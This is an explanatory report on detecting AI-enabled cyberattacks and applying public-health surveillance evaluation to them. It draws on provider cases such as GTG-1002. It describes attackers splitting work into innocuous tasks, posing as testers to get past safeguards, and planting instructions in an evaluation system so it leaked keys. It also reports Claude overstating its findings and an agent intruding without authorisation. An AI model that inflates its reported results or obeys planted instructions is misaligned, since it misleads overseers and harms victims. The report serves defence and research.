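# Detecting AI-enabled cyberattacks early: how to design and judge a surveillance system

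## What would it mean to detect AI-enabled attacks early?

An AI-enabled attack is an unauthorised intrusion into a computer system, or an attempt at one, in which an AI model prepared, assisted or carried out part of the work. Surveillance means continuously collecting, analysing and sharing data about these attacks so that someone can act on it. The term comes from public health, where agencies track disease outbreaks this way. AI involvement is harder to identify than a virus, which a hospital can test for. An attacked company usually has only the damage, some leftover files and its own telemetry (the records that computers, networks and cloud services produce automatically), and a skilled person, an ordinary script and an AI model can all leave much the same records.

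### The stages of an intrusion

Breaking into a network takes many steps, which defenders commonly describe using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. ATT&CK sorts the methods under 15 "tactics", each a goal the attacker pursues. The attacker gathers information about the target (reconnaissance) and acquires tools, servers or accounts (resource development), then gets into the network (initial access) and runs malicious code there (execution). Once inside, attackers try to keep their foothold (persistence), gain higher permissions (privilege escalation), disguise their actions as normal activity (stealth) and break the security tools that would expose the intrusion (defense impairment). Stealing passwords (credential access) and mapping the surroundings (discovery) let them move from one machine to the next (lateral movement). They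 send instructions to the compromised machines (command and control), gather valuable data (collection), and finally steal it (exfiltration) or manipulate and destroy systems (impact). Real intrusions skip, repeat and reorder these stages.

Who could notice an attacker's use of AI depends on where in this sequence it occurs. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 574 (69%) had used Claude to develop capabilities, which mostly meant writing malware. That work happens on the attacker's side, where the victim can't see it. Only 54 (6.5%) had used Claude for lateral movement. The sample covers one company's models and only accounts whose activity the researchers knew in enough detail to classify, so the proportions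 may not hold for attackers in general. If they roughly do, most victims encounter what an AI model produced but can't observe the model being used.

### AI agents and degrees of involvement

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools so it can take a series of actions towards a goal. An agent told to find a way into a server runs a scan, reads the result, picks the next command, and continues until it succeeds or has nothing left to try. An agentic offensive framework, such as ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI or PentAGI, is software that lets AI agents run the stages of an intrusion. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports findings from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which says developers originally designed these frameworks for red teaming, in which security staff attack their own organisation to find its weak points.

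AI can take a larger or smaller part in an intrusion, and three degrees are worth telling apart.

At the lowest degree, AI assists a human who carries out the attack. In February, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers were using AI in this way to become more productive at reconnaissance, deceiving people and developing malware. An operation that Anthropic identified in June 2025 also belongs here because people directed the work throughout, although AI had a bigger role. The attacker entered through compromised VPNs (the encrypted connections staff use to reach a company network from outside).

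In a semi-autonomous attack, AI agents do most of the work and people make the decisions. The standard example is the espionage campaign described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, and considers Chinese state-sponsored, used the coding agent Claude Code to attack roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. After an operator entered a target, the group's framework split the attack into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate by itself, and passed them to separate Claude agents connected to standard security tools. The framework tracked progress and fed the results into the next round of tasks. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and using it, while the human spent two to ten minutes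 reviewing the findings and approving the exploitation. People also authorised the use of stolen passwords and chose what data to take. Anthropic estimates from the tempo, volume and pattern of requests that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Some of the passwords Claude reported obtaining did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

In the third degree, the AI runs on its own. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that Google's analysts named "exploit_agent". It compares the code of widely used software before and after the vendor repairs a flaw, infers the flaw from the change, drafts an exploit and launches it, without human approval at any stage. People were still involved in that somebody built the system, and a configuration file had instructions for its user on where to enter access keys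 for AI models.

It is still unclear how common each degree is. Guru and colleagues found mostly preparation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) found that AI directly executed or orchestrated most of the operations it described, while humans set targets and reviewed the stolen data. Attackers may have given AI a larger role between the two periods, but differences between the samples could also explain the gap. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and novel, so they are poor evidence of what is typical.

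### What there is to detect, and how early

A defender might want to know that an attack is happening, that it uses AI, or that attackers' overall use of AI is changing. It is possible to know one of these without the others. A bank can remove an intruder within minutes and never learn whether it was an AI agent. An AI company can see its model writing malware without knowing whom it will target. A government could know that agents now carry out a large share of intrusions without knowing which ones. Noticing that an attack is under way is the job of ordinary intrusion detection, an established field with its own products and literature. This discussion focuses mainly on recognising AI use in an attack and tracking it across attackers.

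Whether a person or an AI agent carried out an attack seems to matter little to many victims on the day, but it matters to some people who have to plan. Martin reported that the NCSC found none of the weaknesses under attack were new, and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. If the old defences work, a victim has little need to know who or what is attacking. But Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, whose agents checked whether security products recognised its malware and, when one did, rebuilt the malware until the product no longer did. A defender who relies on lists of known malicious files needs to know how many attackers can do this, as does a government deciding whether a particular model needs tighter safeguards.

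"Early" also has two meanings. For a single attack, it means soon enough to interrupt it, which can leave only a few hours. Anthropic recorded one intrusion that went from a single stolen developer token (a digital key to a company's systems) to full control of the victim's cloud environment in about three hours. According to CyberInsider, another attacker built and launched a large credential-theft operation in under six. For a trend, "early" means soon enough for other people to prepare, which leaves weeks or months. A finding that comes too late to help the victim can therefore still be useful to others. Anthropic published its report on GTG-1002 in November 2025, about two months after it detected the campaign. That was too late to stop those intrusions, but the report described a method that, by Anthropic's later account, had spread within a year to every class of attacker it investigated.

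### A case definition

Tracking a trend in attacks requires a consistent rule for what counts as one attack. Public health uses a case definition, which is a written statement of what makes a case suspected, probable or confirmed. Without such a rule, the GTG-1002 campaign could be counted as one attack (one group, one campaign), roughly 30 (the organisations targeted) or a handful (the intrusions that succeeded). An observer who switched from counting campaigns to counting targets would report a roughly thirtyfold rise even if the attacks themselves had not changed.

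A workable draft takes one attacker's operation against one organisation as its unit, and makes GTG-1002 about 30 cases in one campaign. It sets two conditions. There must be an unauthorised intrusion or an attempt at one, and an AI model must have done part of the work. The tiers grade the evidence for the AI's part:

| Tier | Evidence that an AI model did part of the work |
|---|---|
| Suspected | Behaviour that fits an AI agent better than a fixed script or a person, such as commands that adapt to each new result faster than anyone could type. Speed alone is not enough. |
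| Probable | An object that points to AI use, such as files from an agentic offensive framework or malware with built-in instructions to query a language model, but no record of a model at work in this attack. |
| Confirmed | A record of the model's work that investigators can tie to this attack, such as an AI company's logs that match the victim's, or prompts and session files from the attacker's server. |

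Each entry should also state the degree of AI involvement and the stages at which it occurred. It should rate degree and certainty on separate scales, because investigators may confirm that a chatbot polished one phishing email but only suspect that an agent ran an entire intrusion.

If a criminal writes malware with an AI model and then runs it by hand, the draft definition counts the attack, because a model prepared part of it, and records its degree as "assisting a human". A definition this wide might soon cover most cybercrime, since 560 of the 832 accounts in the study by Guru and colleagues were developing malware. But excluding such attacks would be worse, because it would discard what looks like the most common use of AI and hide any shift from preparation to live operation. Recording the degree lets an analyst publish the wide and narrow counts side by side. A case begins only when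 someone attempts an intrusion. In May 2026 Google disclosed that criminals had used AI to help prepare an exploit for a mass exploitation campaign. The Next Web reported that Google's discovery prevented the campaign, but Google itself wrote only that it "may have" done so. If no one launched the exploit, the event was not a case, but a surveillance system should still log it separately as a precursor.

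An ordinary automated scanner is a program that checks internet addresses for known weaknesses. Criminals relied on such programs long before language models. A scanner fails the draft's second condition because no AI model takes part. Scanners also work much faster than humans, so speed alone cannot make a case suspected. A rule that flagged every inhumanly fast visitor would flag so many scanners that the few AI agents would be hard to find among them. Adaptation might distinguish an agent, such as reading an unexpected error message and trying something that fits it. If an AI model wrote the scanner, however, an attack with it counts, just as an attack with AI-written malware does.

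An authorised penetration test run by an agent is the hardest of the three to classify. When a company hires testers to break in and they use an agentic offensive framework, the telemetry may look exactly like that of a crime. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* points out that criminals use the same open-source testing tools in real attacks. The test is not a case, because the owner agreed to it, but the traffic may not show that. Investigators therefore have to confirm permission with the system's owner rather than rely on the tester's word. The GTG-1002 operators got Claude to cooperate by posing as employees of legitimate security firms, and one extortionist in Anthropic's September cases claimed to have collected official rewards from two of the victim companies for reporting flaws. The definition should not require malice. Otto mentions an incident in the summer of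 2026 in which an OpenAI agent hacked the development platform Hugging Face, apparently without aiming at specific targets. That intrusion was unauthorised whether or not anyone intended harm.

### The gap in February 2026 and since

A definition helps a government only if the government can apply it. In *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They're Happening* (February 2026), Egan and Nie of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote that the US government had "no systematic way to identify whether a cyberattack resulted from novel AI capabilities" or from conventional methods. They pointed out that Anthropic caught GTG-1002 only because the group used Anthropic's own service. No provider monitors an attacker who runs an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download. Egan and Nie added that working out why a system failed is slow even without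 AI. When Australia's online census crashed in 2016, officials feared a foreign espionage campaign, and investigators took months to establish that an amateur attack had brought down a badly built system. Egan and Nie assert that the government lacks a way to identify AI-enabled attacks without documenting this agency by agency, but their reasoning fits the known cases, and they propose a review board to fill the gap.

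By late 2026 there was clear evidence of AI-enabled attacks. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) described attackers using agentic frameworks for highly automated intrusions, and Anthropic found operators ranging from state services to lone individuals. According to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), British experts had not, as of 3 November, seen exploitation rise to match the large number of newly found flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Researchers disagree about whether such attacks are hard to detect. In *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents*, Kraprayoon, Staes-Polet and colleagues expect them to be far harder to detect than traditional ones. Google's analysts found the opposite in the tools they examined, which gave up stealth for speed and left noisy traces.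 But analysts mostly catch the noisy attackers, so this is weak evidence about those they miss.

Egan and Nie's statement still seems to hold for the US government. In June, Guru and colleagues complained that ATT&CK had no entries for an AI that directs an attack by itself. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) records that the October version added AI-enabled techniques and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. Investigators can now describe AI use better once they know of it, but they cannot use the catalogue to determine whether it occurred. The NCSC's finding shows that a government agency can notice a change in how attackers work when victims report to it, but the NCSC is British. The public American cases came largely from companies looking at their own customers or their own investigations. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* notes that many incidents are never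 investigated deeply enough to settle whether AI was involved.

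## How does public health judge a surveillance system, and does the method carry over?

In 1988 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a method for deciding whether a surveillance system is worth running. Its *Guidelines for Evaluating Surveillance Systems* set out seven attributes to examine: simplicity, flexibility, acceptability, sensitivity, predictive value positive, representativeness and timeliness. *Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems* (German, Lee and colleagues, 2001) added data quality and stability. Improving one attribute often worsens another. For example, a health department that wants to hear of more cases usually has to accept reports on weaker evidence, which brings in more false reports that take staff and time to check. An evaluator therefore has to know what a system is for before deciding which weaknesses matter.

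### The evaluation, task by task

The 2001 version has six tasks. First, the evaluator brings in the stakeholders, meaning the people who supply the data and those who will use the findings. Second, the evaluator describes the system, including why the disease matters (how many people catch it, how severe it is and whether it can be prevented), the system's objectives, its case definition, the population it covers, the route each report takes, and the staff and money it uses. Third, the evaluator sets the purpose of the evaluation and the standard the system has to meet. Doing this before seeing the results makes it harder to excuse poor ones.

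In the fourth and largest task, the evaluator gathers evidence on the nine attributes and on usefulness, which is the overall test. A system is useful if it helps people prevent, control or understand a disease. German and colleagues accept any one of six contributions as enough: catching cases in time to treat them, measuring the size of a problem, revealing trends and outbreaks, showing whether a control programme works, improving practice or policy, or stimulating research. The best evidence of usefulness is a list of things people did because of the data. By this standard, a widely read report on AI misuse is not useful if nobody did anything differently after reading it.

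In the fifth task, the evaluator recommends keeping, changing or closing the system, bearing in mind that restarting a closed system can cost far more than maintaining it. The last task is to make sure the people who run and fund the system use the findings.

### Hits, false alarms and misses

Sensitivity and predictive value positive come with formulas. To calculate them, an evaluator sorts everyone under surveillance into four groups:

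| | Has the disease | Does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| **System flags the person** | A: true positives | B: false positives |
| **System does not flag the person** | C: missed cases | D: true negatives |

- Sensitivity = A / (A + C), the true positives divided by all real cases.
- Predictive value positive = A / (A + B), the true positives divided by everyone flagged.
- Specificity = D / (B + D), the share of non-cases that the system correctly leaves unflagged.

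Suppose 100 people in a town of 10,000 catch measles one winter. Doctors report 90 patients, of whom 60 have measles and 30 have some other rash. Then A is 60, B is 30, C is 40 and D is 9,870. Sensitivity is 60/100, or 60%, and predictive value positive is 60/90, or 67%. Now suppose the health department tells doctors to report every rash they see. They report 475 patients and catch 95 of the 100 measles cases, so sensitivity rises to 95%, but predictive value positive falls to 95/475, or 20%. Nurses now visit four families without measles for every one with it. (If measles were rarer, the share of false reports would be higher still.)

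Evaluators can count A and B by investigating the reports they have. CDC cites a study that reviewed the hospital charts of 1,604 patients admitted with a stroke-related diagnosis and confirmed a stroke in 903 of them, a predictive value positive of 56%. C is much harder to count because nobody reported those cases. Evaluators need an outside source, such as medical records, or a statistical estimate based on how much two separate lists of cases overlap.

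A disease surveillance system records a case only if the patient seeks care, the doctor recognises the disease, and someone reports it. While the UK routinely tested only hospital patients and healthcare workers for COVID-19, confirmed cases made up an estimated 4.7% of symptomatic cases, according to *Transitioning towards fit-for-purpose Public Health Surveillance Systems* (2023). Similarly, a surveillance system for AI-enabled attacks records one only if the victim notices the intrusion, an investigator looks for AI use and recognises it, and someone reports it. If each of these four steps happened half the time, the system would record about 6% of attacks.

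A system with low sensitivity can still show a trend, as long as the share of cases it catches stays roughly constant. German and colleagues warn that greater awareness of a disease, or a new test for it, can raise the count even when the disease has not spread.

### Four ways to collect cases

In passive surveillance, a health agency waits for others to report cases, and in active surveillance it contacts them to ask. When Vermont compared the two in 1980–81, the passive system cost the health department an estimated $2,303 over a year, while phoning a sample of medical practices every week cost $19,271. The extra effort can be worthwhile. When Kentucky phoned doctors about hepatitis A for 22 weeks in 1983, it found nine cases that the passive system would have missed, and treating those patients' contacts prevented an estimated seven more. The programme cost $5,616, or about $800 per case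 prevented. But CDC cites a trial in which active surveillance raised sensitivity without improving timeliness.

In the cyber version of passive surveillance, a government agency waits for victims to report attacks or for AI companies to publish what they found. In an active system, the agency would call incident-response firms, the companies that investigate break-ins, each week and ask whether they had seen signs of AI use.

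Sentinel surveillance relies on a few chosen sites that report in detail, such as a network of family doctors who test patients for influenza. In cybersecurity, honeypots play this role. These are decoy systems set up by security researchers to attract attackers. A panel of organisations that agreed to have every intrusion fully examined could also serve as sentinel sites. With either approach, unrepresentative sites would give a skewed picture of attacks overall.

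Syndromic surveillance looks for signs that appear before anyone has a diagnosis, such as school absences, medicine sales and emergency calls. It is fast, but the signs are ambiguous. *Biosurveillance*, a review of such systems, reports that Google estimated influenza from search queries with a lag of one day, compared with 7 to 14 days for CDC's reports. A later assessment, retold in CyberGreen's *Inaugural Workshop on Cyber Public Health* (2024), found that Google's model had predicted twice as many doctor visits as occurred. The cyber equivalent is a change in telemetry across many networks, such as a surge in probing that adapts to each reply, or a shrinking gap between a software patch and the first attack on the flaw it fixes. AI agents or a new scanner could cause either change.

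An AI company's logs resemble the records of a diagnostic laboratory, which knows only about the samples it receives.

### Nine questions about AI-enabled attacks

CDC's definitions are general enough to apply to almost any event that someone wants to track. Each attribute becomes a question that the operator of a surveillance system for AI-enabled attacks could answer with a number or a test:

| Attribute | What it means | Question for AI-enabled attacks |
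|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Easy structure and operation | Can an investigator decide from the written case definition, without expert help, whether an attack counts? |
| Flexibility | Adapts to new needs at little cost | When a new agentic offensive framework appears, how long until the system can record it? |
| Data quality | Complete and valid records | In what share of records is the entry for AI use blank or "unknown"? |
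| Acceptability | Willingness to take part | What share of the AI companies and incident-response firms invited to report actually do so? |
| Sensitivity | Share of true cases detected | Of all AI-enabled attacks in a given month, what share does the system record? |
| Predictive value positive | Share of flagged cases that are true | Of the attacks flagged as AI-enabled, how many really involved an AI model? |
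| Representativeness | Detected cases resemble all cases | Do small victims, poorer countries and attackers with open-weight models appear in their true proportions? |
| Timeliness | Speed between steps | How long after an attack begins does a usable warning reach other defenders? |
| Stability | Works reliably and when needed | Would the figures survive if one AI company stopped publishing or changed how it keeps logs? |

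A system's purpose determines which answers matter most. A system meant to interrupt attacks needs timeliness above all. In CDC's example, officials typically learned of cases of shigellosis, a bowel infection, 11 days after symptoms began, and by then the patient's contacts could already have infected others. A system meant to follow a trend can work with such a delay, but it needs steady sensitivity and data that keep arriving.

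### Where the analogy fails

Publishing the traces that an agentic framework leaves can prompt attackers to remove them, whereas publishing a description of measles does not change the disease. One Russian espionage group's agents rebuilt malware as soon as security products recognised it, which shows how quickly attackers can adapt. Removing traces makes the system less sensitive, so a fall in detected attacks could mean that attackers have given up or that they have learned to hide. It also makes the data less representative, because careless attackers will dominate the records.

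CyberGreen's workshop discussed the objection that health has "mindless adversaries" while security has intelligent ones. The organisers rightly replied that public health has human opponents too, such as the companies that promote smoking, but those companies do not hide the smokers. Illegal drug use is a closer precedent, because people have reason to conceal it and the drugs on sale keep changing. *Evaluating Behavioral Health Surveillance Systems* (Azofeifa, Stroup and colleagues, 2018) adapts CDC's attributes to drug use and mental health, and adds population coverage, the extent to which the people in the data match the population of interest. The US national drug survey, for example, leaves out prisoners and homeless people who do not use shelters. AI companies' logs have a similar gap, because they leave out everyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines.

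For conditions with no definitive test, Azofeifa and colleagues list four substitutes: regression, simulation, estimates from overlapping lists, and "network scale-up", in which researchers ask people how many drug users they know and extrapolate from the answers. Researchers could similarly ask investigators how many AI-enabled intrusions their colleagues have handled. Dykstra and Yurcik (2026), in *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity*, point out that people can wipe and restart a compromised computer, which makes controlled experiments possible. Epidemiologists could not ethically release measles to test a reporting system, but a surveillance agency could hire testers to run AI agents against organisations that agreed to it, then count how many of the staged attacks the system recorded. The result would apply only to the tools the testers used, but repeating the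 exercise would show whether the system's sensitivity to those tools was falling.

The lack of a laboratory test for AI use mainly makes predictive value positive harder to estimate, because an evaluator who can't tell true cases from false ones can't fill in A and B. The three tiers of the case definition partly solve this problem, since an analyst can publish each tier separately and follow up a sample of cases from the weaker tiers.

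Another remedy, from surveillance of vaccine-preventable diseases, is to record how thoroughly people looked for cases. German and colleagues recommend tracking how many suspected cases officials investigated and ruled out. Cyberattack records should likewise separate "nobody checked for AI use" from "investigators checked and found none", because a system that counts both as a no will understate the problem by an unknown amount. In many incidents, nobody knows how the attacker got in. Shostack, Camp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons for Cybersecurity from the American Public Health System* that it would be worth learning what fraction of incidents this is true of, and why.

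Private ownership of the data damages a surveillance system's acceptability, representativeness and stability, because a company can decline to share, share only what suits it, or stop sharing. It can also publish numbers that nobody else can interpret. In *Cybersecurity Public Health*, Adam Shostack of the CyberGreen Institute, which promotes public health methods in cybersecurity, gives the example of a security vendor's report. Manufacturers made up 16% of the customers requesting help after an attack, down from 25% a year earlier. The 16% would be a sign of good security if manufacturers were 32% of the vendor's customers, and of poor security if they were 8%, but the report didn't include their share. Similarly, readers can't interpret an AI company's number of banned accounts unless the company also says how many accounts it has and how many it examined.

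Many American doctors in private practice also resisted disease reporting, which they saw as unpaid work and a threat to their authority, according to *Malware and Disease*, a 2016 comparison of the two fields. Health officials won them over around 1900 by promising not to interfere with private care. Acceptability in public health therefore came partly from a political bargain, and AI companies might accept one too. Participants at the CyberGreen workshop suggested protecting cloud providers from legal liability for what they report, possibly with customers' names removed. Shostack wants a neutral statistics bureau to hold such data, because software makers may prefer to play malware down and security companies may prefer to exaggerate it.

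Surveillance of cyberattacks is less sensitive and less timely without a legal duty to report them. American doctors can lose their licences for failing to report certain diseases, but cybersecurity has no comparable licence. Some duties to report breaches exist, but Shostack and colleagues note that current systems mostly serve consumer protection or immediate threat information and do not require details of how the attack worked. A victim could therefore comply fully without being asked about AI. Even in medicine, reporting is partly voluntary. Doctors must report to their states, but the states report to CDC voluntarily, and in practice they do. One proposal at the workshop was to compel companies to disclose incidents after 12 months, which would help measure trends but would be far too late for a warning.

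### What cyber public health has achieved

Attempts to copy CDC go back at least to 1998, when President Bill Clinton issued a directive encouraging industry to set up a single centre for sharing information about attacks, with CDC as a possible model. According to *Malware and Disease*, companies instead founded at least 19 separate centres for different industries. Response teams also used different names for the same malware and counted it differently, which made their statistics hard to compare.

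More recent work has produced concepts and proposals that have changed how some researchers think about the problem, but it has not yet supplied the counts that the method depends on. CyberGreen's *Public Health & Cyber Public Health* (2022) used a public health textbook as a framework for applying the field's lessons to cybersecurity. In January 2024 CyberGreen and Google gathered about 35 people for the workshop, which produced a list of possible harms, data sources and research questions. Dykstra and Yurcik later wrote that the workshop had reached consensus on three points, although the workshop's report states that it should not be taken as a consensus of the participants. Shostack and colleagues then proposed a federal Bureau of Cyber Public Health Statistics. In February 2026 Dykstra and Yurcik were still calling for a national system, and still found no agreed definition of the population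 to protect or the outcomes to measure.

The public health method has one measured success in computer security, and it predates all the recent reports. In 2010 Shostack, then working on Windows security at Microsoft, started a project named after Broad Street, the London street where the physician John Snow traced cholera to a water pump in 1854. Shostack combined counts of new infections with data on how malware spread, and used them to persuade Microsoft to distribute a fix for AutoRun, a Windows feature that could start programs automatically from a USB stick or disc. In *Cyber Public Health workstream*, Shostack estimates from Microsoft's published reports that the fix led to roughly a million fewer infections a month, though other changes may have contributed to the drop. But Microsoft could count infections on its customers' computers and send those computers the fix, while an AI company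 that finds its model being misused often can't do either for the victims.

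## What can AI companies see in their own logs?

When an attacker uses a commercial AI model, every request passes through the servers of the company that runs it. The company's logs can hold the attacker's instructions, the commands an agent issued in response, and the output returned from the victim's network. Unlike most victims' telemetry, these logs can prove that the attacker used a model. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* calls them the clearest and most detailed source of information on AI use in attacks.

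Parts of a logged conversation can be false, though. Anthropic reports that during the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, Claude sometimes presented public information as an important discovery, so an investigator who believed every success it claimed would have counted too many. The logs also don't show what attackers do with a model's output elsewhere. If someone has a model write malware and then runs it from a rented server, the provider's logs won't show the attack.

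### From a flagged request to a public report

Detection usually starts with a classifier, a program that reads requests or answers and estimates whether they belong to a forbidden category. Anthropic also uses probes, which look for warning signs in the model's internal activity instead of its text. Guru and colleagues write that the company blocks some requests to its most capable models as they arrive, such as those for ransomware or mass data theft. Scanning a network for weaknesses is harder to judge because defenders do it too. Anthropic sends the riskier requests of this kind through a verification programme for security professionals.

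Investigators then review what the users of suspicious accounts have been doing, look for other accounts in the same operation and try to identify the targets. They can learn more about an intruder this way than most victims could. For example, in its September 2026 report Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about fifty organisations, and identifies two of its operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. One of them was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at a Chinese security company.

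Next, the provider bans the accounts, warns victims and authorities where it thinks this is appropriate, and uses what it learned to improve its classifiers. In the GTG-1002 case, this work took ten days, and Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, before it had mapped the whole operation. Early bans protect the remaining targets but also tip off the attackers.

Publication comes last, if it comes at all.

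AI companies learn of some cases from outsiders. Anthropic found a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic only after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Wagner mercenary group. Either Anthropic's own systems had not flagged the account, or nobody had acted on the flag. The case involved propaganda rather than hacking, but Anthropic's threat investigators handle both.

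### The study of 832 banned accounts

The largest published set of provider data on AI-enabled attacks comes from a study by Guru and colleagues of accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic's automated safeguards and investigators had found these accounts. The study covers the 832 accounts that had enough detail to classify, and it does not give the total number banned. Someone who asked for one phishing email and never came back would probably have been excluded. The results therefore describe attackers who were caught and who left a long record of activity.

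The researchers summarised each account's activity, extracted the techniques described in the summary and matched them to the ATT&CK catalogue. They recorded 13,873 actions covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics in the catalogue at the time. That is about 17 actions per account, close to the median of 16 different techniques per account, so an "action" seems to be one technique noted for one account, not one command. If so, an agent that scanned a thousand servers and a person who asked for help with a single scan could look much the same in the totals.

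Most accounts used Claude to prepare and to hide. Some 84% sought help with evading defences, and 65% with disguising files or code. Only the 54 accounts mentioned earlier, 6.5% of the total, used it for lateral movement, which made up 0.7% of all recorded actions. Most attackers had a tool for live work, since 80% had misused Claude Code, which can run commands itself. They may have preferred to do the delicate part by hand, or they may have switched at that stage to a model that Anthropic doesn't run, which the study could not have detected.

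*What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection* (Cardiet, Abzug and colleagues, 2026) notes that defenders miss most of this work. Provider logs therefore fill a gap in victims' telemetry.

#### The risk score

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a score from 0 to 100, which they call the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES). It has three inputs:

- the attacker's threat profile, which includes technical skill
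- how much the model contributed to the harm the user asked for
- the observed or potential impact

ARiES adds its risk factors instead of multiplying them, as traditional formulas do, so a zero in one factor doesn't make the whole score zero. Suppose a user with clear criminal intent gets Claude to produce working malware, but nobody knows of a victim. Multiplying would give a score of zero, while adding still counts the intent and the help the model gave. The score ranks cases by how worrying they are, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

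Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Removing it left the top six accounts in the same order and barely changed the ranking of the others. This suggests that technical skill wasn't driving the results, but it doesn't establish that high scorers do more damage. Testing that would require comparing the scores with the harm victims later suffered, which Anthropic mostly can't observe.

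The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers accept that better detection may explain part of the increase. Attackers' requests shifted modestly in the same direction. Mapping of user accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while development of malware and other capabilities fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%.

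Lateral movement was the best single marker of a high score. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Part of this gap may come from the scoring itself, because lateral movement is one of the activities the study weights most heavily.

GTG-1002 scored the maximum of 100 but used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk accounts. A provider that looked for unusually long lists of techniques would have missed the most serious case in its data. GTG-1002 stood out because an AI agent chained the techniques together and decided what to do next, which a list of techniques does not show.

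### How Anthropic found GTG-1002

The group posed as security testers and split its attack into small tasks, so each request would have looked like an ordinary security test to a classifier that checked requests one at a time.

Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack, in mid-September 2025, because the activity was sustained. At the attack's peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than a person could type. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote out, and Anthropic interprets this as a sign that the model was sorting through stolen material rather than explaining things to a human reader. Outsiders cannot check these patterns because Anthropic did not publish the logs.

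This kind of detection works only if an attack goes on for a while. GTG-1002 had already broken into several organisations before the pattern stood out, and a lone attacker who needs three hours for one victim might finish before any pattern forms. Anthropic has since improved its classifiers and begun prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic is also developing signals for behaviour that ATT&CK did not describe at the time, such as long chains of unsupervised steps or a model changing its approach without being told to.

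The report soon became a standard reference. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)* lists the techniques the group used and cites Anthropic as the source. Defenders can now plan against the campaign using a common description, but they also rely on any mistakes in it, because no other organisation had the logs to check it against.

### What the September 2026 report adds

Anthropic's next large collection of cases covers activity that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says these cases "aren't typical misuse", so they can't be used to estimate how common anything is. But they show how attackers get access to commercial models, which affects how much a provider can see.

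Many attackers stole that access. An API key is a string of characters that identifies a paying customer to the provider's servers, and people often leave them in public code or mobile apps by accident. In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist built a scanner that searched for exposed keys, tested them and rotated among the working ones, which mixed the attack traffic with the real owners' traffic. The campaign ran entirely on stolen keys for a month. Anthropic says the hacktivist targeted 42 organisations, most of them connected with European politics, and broke into at least 14.

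Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole AI keys from organisations they had broken into and began using them for their own work. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A Russian-speaking criminal targeted the AI industry. This attacker planted instructions in a system that an AI vendor used for automated evaluations, which made the system reveal its keys to several providers' models. The attacker then tried similar methods on about thirty AI companies in four days.

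The report found no malicious cyber activity on Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos. Anthropic credits the extra safeguards on those models. That explanation is plausible, but a provider would also find nothing if it had missed a few careful attackers.

Outside evidence supports at least one case. The Russian espionage group GTG-20006 had compromised companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to its own servers. In July 2026 Microsoft published a report on the same method of theft, which it had named CaptiveCrunch. Because the two companies described the operation from different data, readers don't have to rely entirely on one of them.

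### Google and OpenAI

Google can make this sort of comparison internally. It runs the Gemini models and owns Mandiant, a company that investigates break-ins, so for some attacks it can see both the attacker's use of Gemini and the break-in itself. Google's May 2026 report draws on Gemini data, Mandiant's investigations and its analysts' own research. The report names more of the groups involved than Anthropic's study of banned accounts does, but it describes individual cases and gives no comparable count of accounts.

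Some of Google's evidence could only have come from a provider. The North Korean group APT45 sent Gemini thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check exploits for them. Google also examined PROMPTSPY, malware for Android phones that sends Gemini a description of what is on the screen and gets back instructions on where to tap or swipe. The infected phone contacts Google each time. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind the malware, though whoever controls it can send it new Gemini keys.

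Through Mandiant, its investigations arm, Google also sees attacks that used other companies' models. Google believes that the criminals who prepared the mass exploitation campaign disclosed in May did not use Gemini, but it concluded from the style of their code, which included an invented severity score, that some AI model had helped. This is weaker evidence than a log, but Anthropic has no investigations arm of comparable size to gather it.

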